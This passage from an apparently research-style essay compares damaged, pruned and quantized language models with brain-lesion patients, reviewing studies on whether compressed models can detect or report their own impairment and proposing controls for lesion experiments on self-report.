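Two examples show how hard these scores can be to interpret. In SST-2, the model labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. In BoolQ, it answers yes-or-no questions about a passage. The table gives the scores for LIME's explanations.

| | Accuracy | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Calibration error (lower is better) |
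|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mistral 7B on SST-2** | | | | |
| Intact | 0.689 | 0.110 | 0.126 | 0.105 |
| Attention removed from 1 layer | 0.790 | 0.049 | 0.029 | 0.213 |
| Attention removed from 6 layers | 0.683 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.101 |
| **Llama-3 8B on BoolQ** | | | | |
| Intact | 0.821 | 0.384 | 0.127 | 0.060 |
| Attention removed from 1 layer | 0.820 | 0.088 | 0.349 | 0.059 |
| Attention removed from 3 layers | 0.821 | 0.369 | 0.126 | 0.056 |

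Removing attention from one layer of Mistral raised its accuracy by 10 percentage points, but cut comprehensiveness by more than half and doubled calibration error. This might look like a model that became better at a task but worse at estimating its own accuracy.

A simpler explanation is that Mistral's confidence hardly moved while its accuracy rose. If the intact model was generally underconfident, its average confidence was about 0.689 − 0.105 = 0.584. The same calculation for the pruned model gives 0.790 − 0.213 = 0.577. The pruned model cannot have been overconfident throughout, because its average confidence would then be 0.790 + 0.213 = 1.003, above the maximum of 1. So the calibration error probably grew because confidence failed to rise with accuracy, not because confidence became more erratic.

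Sufficiency also improved, falling from 0.126 to 0.029, which complicates the claim that the explanations became less faithful. Both scores fell because Mistral's confidence now changed less when the important words were removed and when only those words were left. Tropeano and colleagues acknowledge that both measures depend on the model's confidence.

Mistral's accuracy is also an unstable measure of skill here. It fell to 0.532, close to guessing, when the researchers removed attention from 11 layers, but returned to 0.789 when they removed it from 13. A model is unlikely to lose the ability to judge film reviews and then regain it by losing more of its network. Pruning seems more likely to have shifted the model's bias toward one label over the other.

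Llama-3 8B on BoolQ is a cleaner case. When the model lost attention in one layer, its accuracy and calibration barely changed, but both of LIME's scores became much worse and Kernel SHAP's scores also worsened.

But removing attention from two more layers brought both scores almost back to normal. If good explanations had depended on something in the first layer, these further removals should not have restored them. The first removal may have changed how the model reacts to texts with missing words, which LIME gives it as input, and the later removals may have happened to offset that change.

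Bekir and colleagues suggested that split-brain patients might show little disconnection until surgeons have cut almost all the fibres. The Llama results instead show a sharp change after the smallest cut and a recovery after larger ones. Anyone testing a pruned model's explanations should therefore test the exact version they intend to use, since a more heavily pruned version may do better.

### An agent with a removable self-model

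The clearest separation of skill from self-knowledge comes from a much simpler system. In *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, Phua (2025) built small agents that move around a grid. In one experiment, an agent received a noisy cue, classified it as one of two types, and reported its confidence from 0 to 1. Confidence above 0.5 counted as a bet, which gained a point if the answer was right and lost one if it was wrong.

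The agent stored information about the cue in a small memory, which Phua calls a workspace. A separate part of the network, the self-model, received a summary of the workspace together with the agent's other internal activity and the action it was about to take. Phua trained 20 copies of the agent, then tested each with the self-model intact and with its output replaced by zeros.

| | Self-model intact | Self-model removed |
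|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 88.5% | 88.2% |
| Type-2 AUROC | 0.92 | 0.50 |

The agents were just as accurate without a self-model, but their type-2 AUROC, the probability that a right answer received more confidence than a wrong one, fell to chance. Fleming and colleagues' patients with prefrontal damage also kept their accuracy but lost only some of their insight into it. Phua compares the damaged agents to people with blindsight.

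The agent's design largely guaranteed this result. Its confidence came only from the self-model, so without one it gave nearly the same confidence, about 0.54, to good and bad answers alike. Constant confidence always produces an AUROC of 0.50. Its decisions about the cue came directly from the workspace, and Phua chose this wiring so that removing the self-model would leave performance intact. In another version of the agent, actions depended on the self-model, so removing it would probably impair both the agent's decisions and its confidence ratings.

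Phua also trained the agent's confidence directly, by rewarding the agent for predicting whether its upcoming decision would be right. The experiment shows that a network can have separable parts for doing a task and judging its own performance if someone builds and trains it that way. It provides no evidence that a language model develops such parts on its own, a question that Kumaran and colleagues' experiments on Gemma also left open.

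Phua calls the result a double dissociation but did not show the reverse pattern, in which the agent's decisions fail while its confidence stays informative.

Phua disabled the workspace while leaving the self-model intact, which tests what a monitor does when it loses its main source of information. The agent's confidence became uninformative, with an AUROC of 0.49. It also declined to bet on 13.6% of trials, up from 4.4%, although one might expect overconfidence when nothing indicates a fault. The agent was more cautious than the split-brain patients, who gave confident explanations when the relevant information was missing. But it still bet on most trials, and it could only output a number, so it could not have invented a story.

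With its self-model removed, the agent would have bet on nearly every answer, right or wrong. Its confidence of 0.54 was low for an agent that is right 88% of the time, but just high enough to count as a bet. GY, the blindsight patient, was too cautious by comparison, betting high on only about half of his correct answers.

### Do damaged models resemble patients?

These comparisons assume that damage to a network resembles damage to a brain in some useful way. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly with aphasia, which is a loss of skill rather than self-knowledge but has well-described symptoms that can be recognized in text. If damaged models reproduced the familiar types of aphasia, it would be more reasonable to expect something like anosognosia too.

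*Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* compared five damaged models of about a billion parameters with 6,000 speech samples from people, most of whom had aphasia. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked each response for the same list of symptoms. All the symptoms appeared in the damaged models, but in very different proportions than in the human samples.

| Symptom | People | Damaged models |
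|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Trouble finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Speech with little content | 14.1% | 0.2% |
| Getting stuck in repetition | 10.9% | 43.4% |
| Going off topic | 31.6% | 39.4% |

One damaged model, asked to describe a scene, repeated "The boy is pushing the girl." The symptoms also combined differently in the models than in people. In a smaller set of samples that human experts had assessed, 33 pairs of symptoms tended to occur together in people, but only three did in the models. A fixed rule matched 50 of the 306 human samples, but none of the 255 model samples, to a classical type of aphasia.

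Some of the difference arises because the researchers had the models always choose the most likely next token, which makes repetition more common. Removing weights from the MLPs tended to produce vague, formulaic or off-topic text, whereas damage to attention caused relatively more errors of form and fluency. Damage in early layers had the largest effects, and damage beyond about 70% of the way through a model had almost none.

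The results may not apply directly to larger models, which are harder to damage. In a model with 7 billion parameters, disabling part of a single layer produced no detectable symptoms. A larger model's self-reports might therefore become somewhat less accurate without any change in its language that would alert a user.

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) reached a more positive conclusion by searching for lesions that would imitate aphasia. The researchers first trained a classifier to distinguish healthy speech, several types of aphasia, and "model scrambles", meaning the loops and stray symbols typical of a broken language model. They then asked models to tell the story of Cinderella or explain how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Their search for a suitable lesion had three steps:

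1. Disable each attention head separately and rank the heads by how strongly the classifier associates the resulting text with the intended type of aphasia.
2. Disable more and more heads, in that order, until the classifier gives the intended type a probability above 50%.
3. Restore any heads that are not needed to keep it above 50%.

The search succeeded in 38 of 42 combinations of model, task and intended result. The intended results were aphasia in general, Broca's aphasia (halting, ungrammatical speech) and Wernicke's aphasia (fluent speech that makes little sense). Human experts agreed with the classifier's label for 90% of the damaged models' answers, so the resemblance was not just a classifier error.

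Methods that relied mainly on transcripts of human speech, and less or not at all on the classifier, did much worse. The best of them succeeded in 10 of the 42 combinations. An earlier study's method, which matched damaged models to patients by how similar their text was, succeeded in only two.

The two aphasia studies are compatible. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* shows that damaging one component after another usually produces deficits that don't look much like a clinical syndrome. The October study shows that researchers can find damage that does resemble one if they search for it. The systematic lesions are a better guide to what ordinary compression would do, because quantization, like a stroke, isn't targeted to match a textbook syndrome.

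The same problem would arise in a search for artificial anosognosia. If researchers disabled heads until a model denied its own errors, they would probably find a combination that worked. This would not show that the heads normally support self-knowledge, because disabling them might just make the model more likely to say that everything is fine. The researchers would need to test the lesion on questions they had not used to find it. In the October study, the effects of disabling heads carried over to other tasks less well than the effects of steering, which adds a pattern to the model's activations without removing anything.

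The October study also includes a self-report, which the researchers used only as a check. Before asking for the story of Cinderella, they asked each model whether it knew the story. If the intact model said yes, they counted a damaged model's story only if that model also said yes. Some damaged models said they knew the story and then told it in broken or irrelevant language. Their claims may have been true, since a model could still have information about a story that it can no longer tell properly, so these models may differ from a patient who says "I can walk" and then cannot. Because the researchers excluded damaged models that said no, their results cannot show how often damage changes the answer.

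## Can a damaged model notice its own damage?

A compressed model with less faithful explanations would be easier to manage if it could report that something was wrong. Izawa and colleagues tested whether four open models could do this after quantization, comparing Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-32B at their original 16 bits with versions at 8 and 4 bits. The models could not reliably report their condition, although a simple probe could detect it from their activations.

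### Asking a model about its own weights

The researchers asked each version whether it had any internal modification, whether its weights were quantized, and whether those weights were 16-bit, 8-bit or 4-bit. They worded each question 240 ways, which was sensible because wording affects patients' answers so much. The models had to answer without reasoning first.

In the internal condition, a model saw only the question, so any clue had to come from how its altered weights processed it. In the external condition, the conversation also included the model's own answer to an ordinary question, which it could check for signs of damage. The idea came from video replays that have helped some paralysed patients.

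The models could not reliably tell whether they had been quantized, and seeing their own text made no consistent difference. The 8-bit versions gave much the same answers as the 16-bit ones. At 4 bits, Qwen3-8B reported being quantized more often, but Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B hardly changed, and the results varied widely between compression methods. Izawa and colleagues attribute the shifts to a general loss of ability rather than to awareness of the damage. This seems right, since a badly damaged model may answer differently without noticing the damage.

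### A trace the models did not report

The models might have lacked the information, or they might have had it and failed to report it. To find out which, the researchers trained probes to tell the three precisions apart.

One probe classified answers by which of the three versions wrote them, using the 16-bit model's activations as it read each answer. It was right just under 40% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Another probe classified the versions using their own activations as they read the same prompts. Its accuracy was at chance before the first quantized layer, nearly 100% immediately after it, and still above 80% in the last layers.

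The answers therefore contained almost no trace of quantization, which explains why rereading them didn't help. This also makes video replay a poor comparison, because a film of a motionless arm shows the paralysis to anyone who watches, whereas even a trained probe could barely detect quantization in the text. The clinical evidence is also limited. *Systematic Review of the Treatment of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia in Stroke* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2025) found only three studies of video replay, with four patients in total, one of whom relapsed.

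The internal trace was much clearer, but the probe learned from labelled examples of all three versions, while a model runs with only one set of weights and has nothing to compare them with. The trace also indicates a difference that may not be a fault, since the 8-bit versions that the probe easily identified scored within half a point of the originals on two benchmarks.

### Training a model to name its bit-width

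Izawa and colleagues next tried to teach the models to read the trace. They trained a single adapter, shared by all three versions of a model, to give the correct bit-width. All three versions received identical text, so the answer could only come from their activations. On wordings held out of training, accuracy passed 90% within about 600 steps and later reached 100%. When they repeated the training with three identical 16-bit copies, accuracy never rose above chance. The adapter must therefore have relied on differences between the versions' weights.

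But the skill did not transfer to other kinds of quantization. The training had used GPTQ, with the weights in groups of 128. When the researchers moved the adapter to 8-bit versions made with AWQ or plain rounding, the models always answered "16-bit". Even with GPTQ, accuracy fell steeply when the group size was changed to 64 or 256. Training on both GPTQ and AWQ didn't solve the problem.

The adapter had learned which trace went with which label, much as someone can learn to name three clocks by their ticks but may not be able to tell whether a fourth is running slow. Its answers were grounded, in that changing the weights changed them, but they did not depend on loss of precision in general. A test that used only the three training versions would not have revealed this.

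The models did not learn to recognise a fault. After training, the 8-bit and 4-bit versions described themselves as abnormal more often, but so did the undamaged 16-bit versions.

### Noticing a disturbance in one sentence

Models can notice some kinds of damage without special training. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models with 8 to 36 billion parameters. They disturbed the activations for one sentence by setting random values to zero (dropout) or by adding random noise. They then showed each model two sentences and asked which one they had disturbed. Once the disturbance was strong enough, every model was right at least about 80% of the time, and most reached 100%.

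Most models could also report a disturbance when given only one sentence. Without any disturbance, no model said "yes" more than 12.6% of the time. At the highest strengths, most said "yes" at least 66% of the time for dropout and 95.9% for noise. The models still usually said "no" when the researchers asked, for example, whether an English sentence was in French, so the disturbances did not simply make "yes" more likely. Three models did less well, including Olmo3.1-32B, which could locate disturbances accurately but rarely reported one in a single sentence. Its training had made it more likely to say "no" whenever it was unsure.

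Both studies tested Qwen3-32B, which located disturbed sentences perfectly but did not reliably report its own quantization. One plausible reason is that Fornasiere and colleagues left the rest of the prompt undisturbed, which gave the model something normal to compare the sentence with, whereas quantization affects every word and leaves no such comparison. The effects of quantization may also be too weak to notice. Researchers could separate these explanations by using 4-bit weights for one sentence and 16-bit weights for everything else. If the model noticed that sentence but not quantization throughout, the missing comparison would be the more likely reason.

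### Losing a monitor or never having one

Most explanations of anosognosia assume that patients could monitor their movements before the stroke. Izawa and colleagues suggest that language models probably never developed a way to monitor their own precision. Their results support this, because even the 16-bit models could not report their precision. Quantization therefore had no such ability to destroy. Ordinary training also puts little pressure on a model to learn how its weights are stored.

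When a patient no longer notices a limp arm, that is a symptom of brain injury, because they would have noticed it before. A 4-bit model's failure to detect its own quantization is not a symptom in this sense, because the original model wouldn't have detected it either. Similarly, people generally can't feel high blood pressure, and their failure to notice it isn't called anosognosia. To show that damage had destroyed a model's self-monitoring, researchers would need to start with something the intact model can detect, such as an injected concept, and test whether it still can after compression.

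Patients also have memories of their former abilities, but these can mislead them. Lenzoni, Morris and Mograbi (2020), in *The Petrified Self 10 Years After*, review the idea that people with Alzheimer's disease judge themselves by old memories because they cannot update their knowledge of how well they perform. A language model has no memory of what its activations were like before compression. But it may have a similar problem if it retains claims about its abilities from training that are now outdated.

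Izawa and colleagues propose giving models a memory they lack, the trace of their unquantized state. A model would then report any departure from that trace, which might work even for unfamiliar kinds of quantization. But quantization would also alter the weights that store this memory.

A separate copy of the model could serve as a reference instead, but in the one available test this added little. *One Model, Two Precisions* (Khan and T, 2026) tested whether disagreement between an 8-bit model and a lower-precision copy predicted the 8-bit model's errors. For Qwen3-0.6B, the best measure of disagreement predicted errors about as well as the model's own uncertainty about its answer (AUROC 0.684 versus 0.682). The lower-precision copy was more damaged than the 8-bit model, though, so an intact reference might be more useful.

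### Is bit-width the right thing to ask about?

Examiners testing for anosognosia ask patients about their abilities, such as whether they can raise an arm. Asking a model for its bit-width is more like asking a patient which part of the brain has lost its blood supply. Not knowing its bit-width resembles anosognosia only if the model has also lost some ability, and many of these models had lost very little. The table shows how Izawa and colleagues' compressed versions scored on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test.

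| Model | 16-bit score | Change: 8-bit GPTQ | Change: 4-bit GPTQ | Change: 4-bit plain rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 61.6 | +0.1 | −0.3 | −2.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.0 | +0.1 | −4.3 | −6.5 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 65.2 | −0.2 | −2.8 | −4.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 69.1 | −0.1 | −1.3 | −43.3 |

If an 8-bit GPTQ version reports that nothing is wrong, its report is wrong about its weights but roughly right about its abilities. Qwen3-32B with plain 4-bit rounding is a much better counterpart to a paralysed patient. So is Gemma with AWQ, which lost 18.8 points at 8 bits and 25.5 at 4 bits. But the study's main self-report results average across compression methods, so they mix severely damaged versions with nearly intact ones. The researchers also never asked the models whether they could still do particular tasks.

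A model's answers can change even when its score stays almost the same. In Khan and T's study, converting Qwen3-0.6B from 16 to 8 bits changed 5% of its answers, but its accuracy fell only from 49.6% to 49.5%. A user might care about the changed answers, but it is hard to call them a disability.

### Predicting success and failure

A fairer equivalent of "Can you raise your arm?" is to ask a model whether it will succeed at a task, then have it try. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) did this with undamaged models in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* The newest were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every model overestimated how often it would succeed on 1,140 programming tasks, but most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they could do.

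Barkan and colleagues also tested whether models learn from failure. They offered each model nine programming contracts in a row, paying $1 for a success and charging $1 for a failure. They chose the contracts so that the model could complete about half, and showed it the results of its earlier attempts. GPT-4.1 barely changed its behaviour. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the contracts, and its profits rose.

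Sonnet's stated chance of success fell much less than its acceptance rate, and it did not get better at telling which tasks it could do. It had mostly become more cautious, which suggests an aversion to losses rather than better self-knowledge. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), finds that models have a limited ability to predict their performance and generally do not use it to adapt their strategies reliably.

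A model's forecasts may also contain little information about that model in particular. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 models whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks. When one model predicted it could answer a question and another predicted it couldn't, the more confident model was hardly more likely to do better. This small advantage disappeared after Moran and Whiting adjusted for differences in overall performance. On factual questions, the models seemed to agree on which questions were hard and to differ mainly in how readily they answered "yes".

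If this is right, a compressed model might keep making the same forecasts as before, because the questions would look no harder. It would then become more overconfident as its skills declined. Neither study compressed its models, so this is a prediction. Maths questions were an apparent exception, where reasoning models often tried to solve the problem when asked whether they could. If a damaged model did this, its attempt might give it more information than any internal sense of its condition.

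One small study, Cacioli (2026), *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, compared a model's confidence before and after compression. Llama-3-8B answered the same 3,000 trivia questions at 16 bits and at about 5 bits. Its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones about as well after compression as before. Across four subjects, its type-2 AUROC, which measures this ability, ranged from 0.64 to 0.68 at 16 bits and from 0.62 to 0.71 at 5 bits. However, Cacioli measured confidence from the probabilities the model gave to the words of its answers, not from the model's statements about itself.

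### When damage produces too much doubt

Heavier compression can make a model hesitate more, which looks like the opposite of denial. In *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026) studied models that write out their reasoning before answering. When they compressed a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 3 bits using AWQ, its accuracy on 500 maths problems fell from 85.6% to 47.0%, and its reasoning became 4.5 times as long. In 139 of its 265 errors, it reached the right answer but did not settle on it. The original model made only 19 such errors.

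The quantized model's behavior is better explained by changes in its word choices than by the model noticing that it was unreliable. Quantization changed those choices most where the model was already uncertain, often where it might write "wait" or "but". When Lotfi and colleagues made such words less likely, without repairing the weights, errors in which the model abandoned a right answer fell by up to 58%, and accuracy improved. If the words had reflected well-placed doubts, suppressing them should have made the model less accurate.

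## What would prove that damage hit self-report and nothing else?

Suppose an engineer compresses a model and finds that it answers questions as well as before, but its stated confidence no longer separates its right answers from its wrong ones. This suggests that compression damaged something the model needs for self-report and spared what it needs for the task, but that inference can fail in several ways. Neurologists have reasoned this way about brain lesions for well over a century.

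### What one lesion can show

Scans of healthy people can show that a brain region is involved in a task, and lesions can show that the task depends on it (Moore, Demeyere and colleagues, 2023, *Lesion mapping in neuropsychological research*). But damage to different regions may cause the same deficit (Joutsa, Lipsman and colleagues, 2023, *The return of the lesion for localization and therapy*). Amnesia, for example, can follow lesions outside the hippocampus.

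A lesion also doesn't reveal what the damaged part does. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, showed this with the processor from an early Atari games console, which engineers understand completely. They simulated the chip, disabled its transistors one at a time, and checked whether it could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games.

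Some transistors were necessary for only one game, but Jonas and Kording say it would be grossly misleading to call one a "Donkey Kong transistor". These transistors belong to simple circuits, such as ones that add numbers, and are not specific to any game. The lesions might have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation, but a game uses many operations at once.

To report its confidence in an answer, a model has to interpret the question, evaluate its answer and convert the result to the scale the user asked for. Damage to any of these steps could look like a loss of self-knowledge.

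### When self-report is simply harder

A model that loses self-report but keeps its skill shows a single dissociation, which is weak evidence that the damage hit only self-report. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) explains why with the example of a damaged knee. Walking and running use the same knee, but running demands more of it, so someone with a bad knee may walk normally but be unable to run.

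The invented scores below show how the same thing could happen in a network. Each row is a copy of one model with a different share of its weights deleted at random, so none of the damage targets self-report.

| Weights deleted | Task score | Self-report score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 100 |
| 10% | 98 | 80 |
| 20% | 90 | 62 |
| 30% | 50 | 45 |
| 40% | 10 | 35 |

Someone who tested only the copy with 10% of its weights deleted would conclude that the damage had mostly spared the skill and hit self-report. The copy with 40% deleted would seem to show the reverse. Both scores depend only on how many weights survive, but self-report starts to fail sooner and declines more gradually than the skill, so the two copies together look like a double dissociation. Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, calls this a resource artefact.

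The copy with less damage does better on both measures, which makes this double dissociation less convincing than one where each case does better than the other on one measure. Bullinaria describes two patients with reading disorders who come close to that pattern. KT could read every regular word and every made-up word, but only 47% of irregular words. WB could read 90% of real words but not even the simplest made-up ones. Many researchers concluded that the brain has one route for applying spelling rules and another for looking up whole words.

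### Double dissociations from a single system

Dunn and Kirsner (1988) argued in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes* that even this stricter pattern can come from a single process. For example, a model might say "no" whenever someone asks whether it will get a question right. If damage cuts its accuracy from 80% to 40%, the share of its forecasts that are correct rises from 20% to 60%. The damaged copy is then worse at the task but better at self-report than the intact copy, even though the damage affected only its skill at the task.

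Dunn and Kirsner proposed looking instead for a reversed association. This requires one pair of cases in which the same case does better on both tasks, and another pair in which each case does better on a different task. The pessimistic model can't produce both patterns, because its forecasts always improve as its accuracy falls. Kadlec and van Rooij argue in *Beyond Existence* that a reversed association rules out a single process as long as improving that process always moves each score in one direction. It doesn't show that the two processes are independent.

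These assumptions can determine the conclusion. Stephens, Matzke and Hayes (2018) report that most of the evidence for two separate systems of category learning disappears when the assumptions are realistic.

A double dissociation also reveals little about how much two tasks share. Chater points out in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* that one person may be allergic to prawns and another to peanuts, even though people don't digest them with separate systems. Chater also notes that two tasks may dissociate because people can work around a given injury in one task but not the other. Picking fruit and writing on a blackboard both normally use the right hand and the legs, but someone with an injured right hand can pick fruit with the left and can't write well, while someone with injured legs can write sitting down but can't pick fruit. Similarly, a model that writes out its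 reasoning might be able to rebuild a lost answer but not a lost estimate of its confidence, or the reverse.

The best-known demonstration in a network is Plaut's *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (1995), which concerns two more patients with reading disorders. CAV read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete ones, while PW read 13% of abstract words and 67% of concrete ones. Plaut studied a small network that had learned to pronounce 40 words by mapping spelling to meaning and meaning to sound. It had no separate parts for abstract and concrete words.

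Removing connections near the spelling input mainly impaired abstract words. Removing connections to "clean-up" units, which correct errors in the network's representation of a word's meaning, mainly impaired concrete words. The researchers had given concrete words more features of meaning, so those words relied more on the clean-up units. Malharin and colleagues emphasise that random damage to either set of connections could also produce either deficit.

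Malharin and colleagues then tried a simpler network, with only spelling units and meaning units. They trained ten versions, made ten copies of each, and removed 10% to 80% of the connections. Removing connections between spelling and meaning units usually impaired abstract words more, but at every level of damage it impaired concrete words more in some copies. Removing connections among the meaning units disproportionately impaired only concrete words.

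Bullinaria doesn't think Plaut's result overturns the usual inference. The two places Plaut damaged contribute differently to the two kinds of word, so the disagreement is partly about whether to call them modules. Bullinaria also found that very small networks can produce false double dissociations, because a single unit may matter so much that it acts as a module. These effects disappeared in larger networks. Plaut's hidden and clean-up layers had only ten units each, which may explain some of the mixed results.

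Language models are much larger, but their size may not fully protect them. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) found that one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the signal behind true-or-false verdicts in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

Selecting extreme cases is a problem at any size. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* argues that apparent double dissociations in a single-mechanism network can be just the two tails of a bell curve. If researchers damage a model in enough ways, some copies will do unusually badly at self-report and others unusually well. The two most extreme copies prove little unless we know how widely the rest vary.

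### Remote effects and recovery

Damage in one place can also disrupt regions it leaves intact. *Using causal methods to map symptoms to brain circuits in neurodevelopment disorders* notes that lesions in highly connected hubs can cause widespread deficits. Recovery can hide what a damaged region used to do, as it may have done in the split-brain patient B.T. Artificial networks can relearn quickly when retrained, so researchers should test a pruned model's self-reports both before and after retraining.

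Lesion network mapping tries to account for remote effects by inferring them from healthy brains. Nabizadeh and Aarabi (2023), in *Functional and structural lesion network mapping in neurological and psychiatric disorders*, reviewed 52 studies that used the method, including one of anosognosia for hemiplegia. Van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping*, criticize the method on mathematical grounds. It uses a table in which each row lists how strongly one brain region is connected to all the others, and adds up the rows for the damaged regions. As researchers include more lesions in scattered locations, the total approaches the sum of all the rows, which shows only which regions are well connected in general.

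One of their tests used lesions that had disrupted patients' sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's own actions. They randomly relocated the lesions 1,000 times and repeated the analysis. The new maps were usually very similar to the original, with a median correlation of 0.75 or 0.84, depending on how they randomized the locations.

Shan Siddiqi and Michael Fox, who use the method, reply that good studies also test whether a map is specific to one condition, and they say their reanalysis supports the method. Van den Heuvel told The Transmitter that extra tests cannot fix a method that draws every map from the same table. František Váša, a neuroscientist at King's College London, thinks the truth is between these two positions. That seems reasonable, since van den Heuvel and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.40 across 102 published maps. The maps overlap a lot for such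 different conditions, but they are far from identical.

Researchers looking for a self-report network in a language model could make the same mistake. They should also run their whole analysis on random lesions and see whether it still finds one.

### What ablation does to a network

Ablation is much more precise than a stroke, but a network can also compensate for the damage. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers ablated one attention layer in a language model, another layer made up for some of the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured this for individual attention heads in Pythia-1B, a small open model, using a million tokens of text. For many heads in the later layers, the network partly compensated when that head was ablated.

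In a redundant network, a deficit may appear only when the main circuit and its backups are both gone. A component may therefore matter for self-report even if removing it alone changes little. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) proposes removing the main circuit first and then checking which of the remaining components have become important.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that some apparent repair is nothing of the kind. After finding the neurons behind the true-or-false verdicts, they varied the neurons' signal by degrees. On their scale, λ = 1 is the normal signal, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 substitutes the signal for the opposite verdict. Between −1 and 1, most of the later components they tested followed a simple rule:

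contribution to the correct verdict = *a* + *γ*λ

Here *a* is the part of the component's contribution that doesn't depend on the main neurons, and *γ* is how strongly the component responds to them. Suppose *a* is 0.5 and *γ* is −2. In the intact model the component contributes 0.5 − 2 = −1.5, so it works against the correct verdict. When λ falls to 0, it contributes 0.5 and supports the verdict. The component follows the same rule before and after the damage, even though it looks like a backup that switches on afterward. Of the 81 components that the main neurons could influence, 52 counteracted the main signal in this way and 16 reinforced it. Ahmad and colleagues had chosen components associated with words for truth and falsity, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere.

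The value researchers substitute for a component's output also matters. On this scale, zero ablation and mean ablation can correspond to different values of λ, and those values vary from prompt to prompt. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is also arbitrary, because there is no reason to expect a component to be neutral at zero. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains that zeroing even an irrelevant component can push later ones outside their normal range. Those components may then fail even though they are undamaged, much as a stroke can disrupt distant brain regions.

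Mean ablation is less disruptive but leaves some information in place. It removes what varies across the reference texts and keeps what they have in common, according to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024). If every reference text were a question to the model about itself, any signal marking a question as being about the model would remain.

Even a gentle ablation may do harm simply because it disturbs a sensitive place. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, tested this in networks that classify images. They replaced the output of one block at a time with its average. For comparison, they made a change of the same size with its values shuffled, so that it no longer corresponded to what the block had computed.

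In the smallest MambaVision model, removing a block lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average, and the shuffled change lowered it by almost exactly the same amount. In DeiT-Small, an image network that uses only attention, removing a block lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the shuffled change did. So the comparison can detect the loss of useful content, but removing single MambaVision blocks caused little such loss. Removing all the MambaVision blocks of one type together lowered accuracy by 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of the separate losses, which shows that the blocks did important work that single ablations had hidden.

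### A minimum design

A convincing experiment would have to rule out most of these explanations at once. Gemma 3 27B would be a good subject, because the confidence estimate that Kumaran and colleagues traced in it is informative enough (a type-2 AUROC of 0.71) that a lesion could make it worse. Suppose researchers have identified a few components that they suspect produce the estimate, using questions they won't use again. They would then need at least five things.

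1. Graded damage. They should weaken the components in several steps and measure accuracy and type-2 AUROC at each one. With only one level of damage, they couldn't tell a selective lesion from two curves that fall at different rates. Repeating the steps with zeros and with averages would show whether the result depends on the replacement value.

2. Random lesions matched for task cost. At each step, they should make perhaps 100 random lesions in the same layers that lower accuracy by the same amount. Suppose the suspected components and the random lesions all cost 2 points of accuracy. If the random lesions leave the AUROC between 0.65 and 0.70 but the targeted one cuts it to 0.55, general damage is a poor explanation. The random lesions should also disturb the activations about as much as the targeted one. Otherwise, if the targeted lesion cost no accuracy, a trivially small random lesion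 would count as a match.

3. Control reports about another system. The researchers should also have Gemma rate a different model's answers on the same scale, choosing questions on which the intact Gemma judges both sets of answers equally well. If both kinds of rating get worse, the lesion has probably damaged Gemma's ability to judge answers or use the scale. The difficulty has to match because the harder kind of rating could fail first for the same reason that running fails before walking.

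4. The reverse lesion. They should look for damage that lowers Gemma's accuracy but leaves its confidence informative about the answers it now gives. Each damaged copy would then be better than the other at something, which the invented scores above could not produce. With several strengths of both lesions, there would also be enough cases to look for a reversed association.

5. Restoration of the lost signal. They should save the relevant activation from the intact model and insert it into the damaged one as it processes the same question and answer. If Gemma's confidence becomes informative again, the rest of its reporting machinery probably still works. They should also insert an activation from a question that produced the opposite level of confidence, which should push the rating the wrong way. If both activations improve the rating equally, they may only be returning later layers to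 their normal range.

It would also help to run a control with scrambled labels and measure the size of each inserted change, as in Eftekharizadeh's experiments.

If Gemma's confidence is as generic as the forecasts that Moran and Whiting studied, a lesion might impair both its ratings of itself and its control ratings of the other model. That result wouldn't show damage to self-report alone, but it would suggest that Gemma's "self-report" had mostly been a judgement about the question.

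If the targeted lesion has no effect, the researchers should try removing likely backup components before they conclude that the lesioned ones don't matter. If the lesion passes all five tests, it may still have damaged abilities they didn't measure. A lesion that spares trivia might damage translation, so they should test unrelated skills as well.

An engineer with a quantized model can't choose which components the damage hits, but most of the design still applies. The engineer can vary the damage by quantizing the model to several bit-widths. For a matched comparison, they can add random noise to the original weights until accuracy falls by the same amount. They can also restore one layer at a time to 16 bits. If the self-reports recover and accuracy barely changes, that layer is probably worth storing at higher precision.

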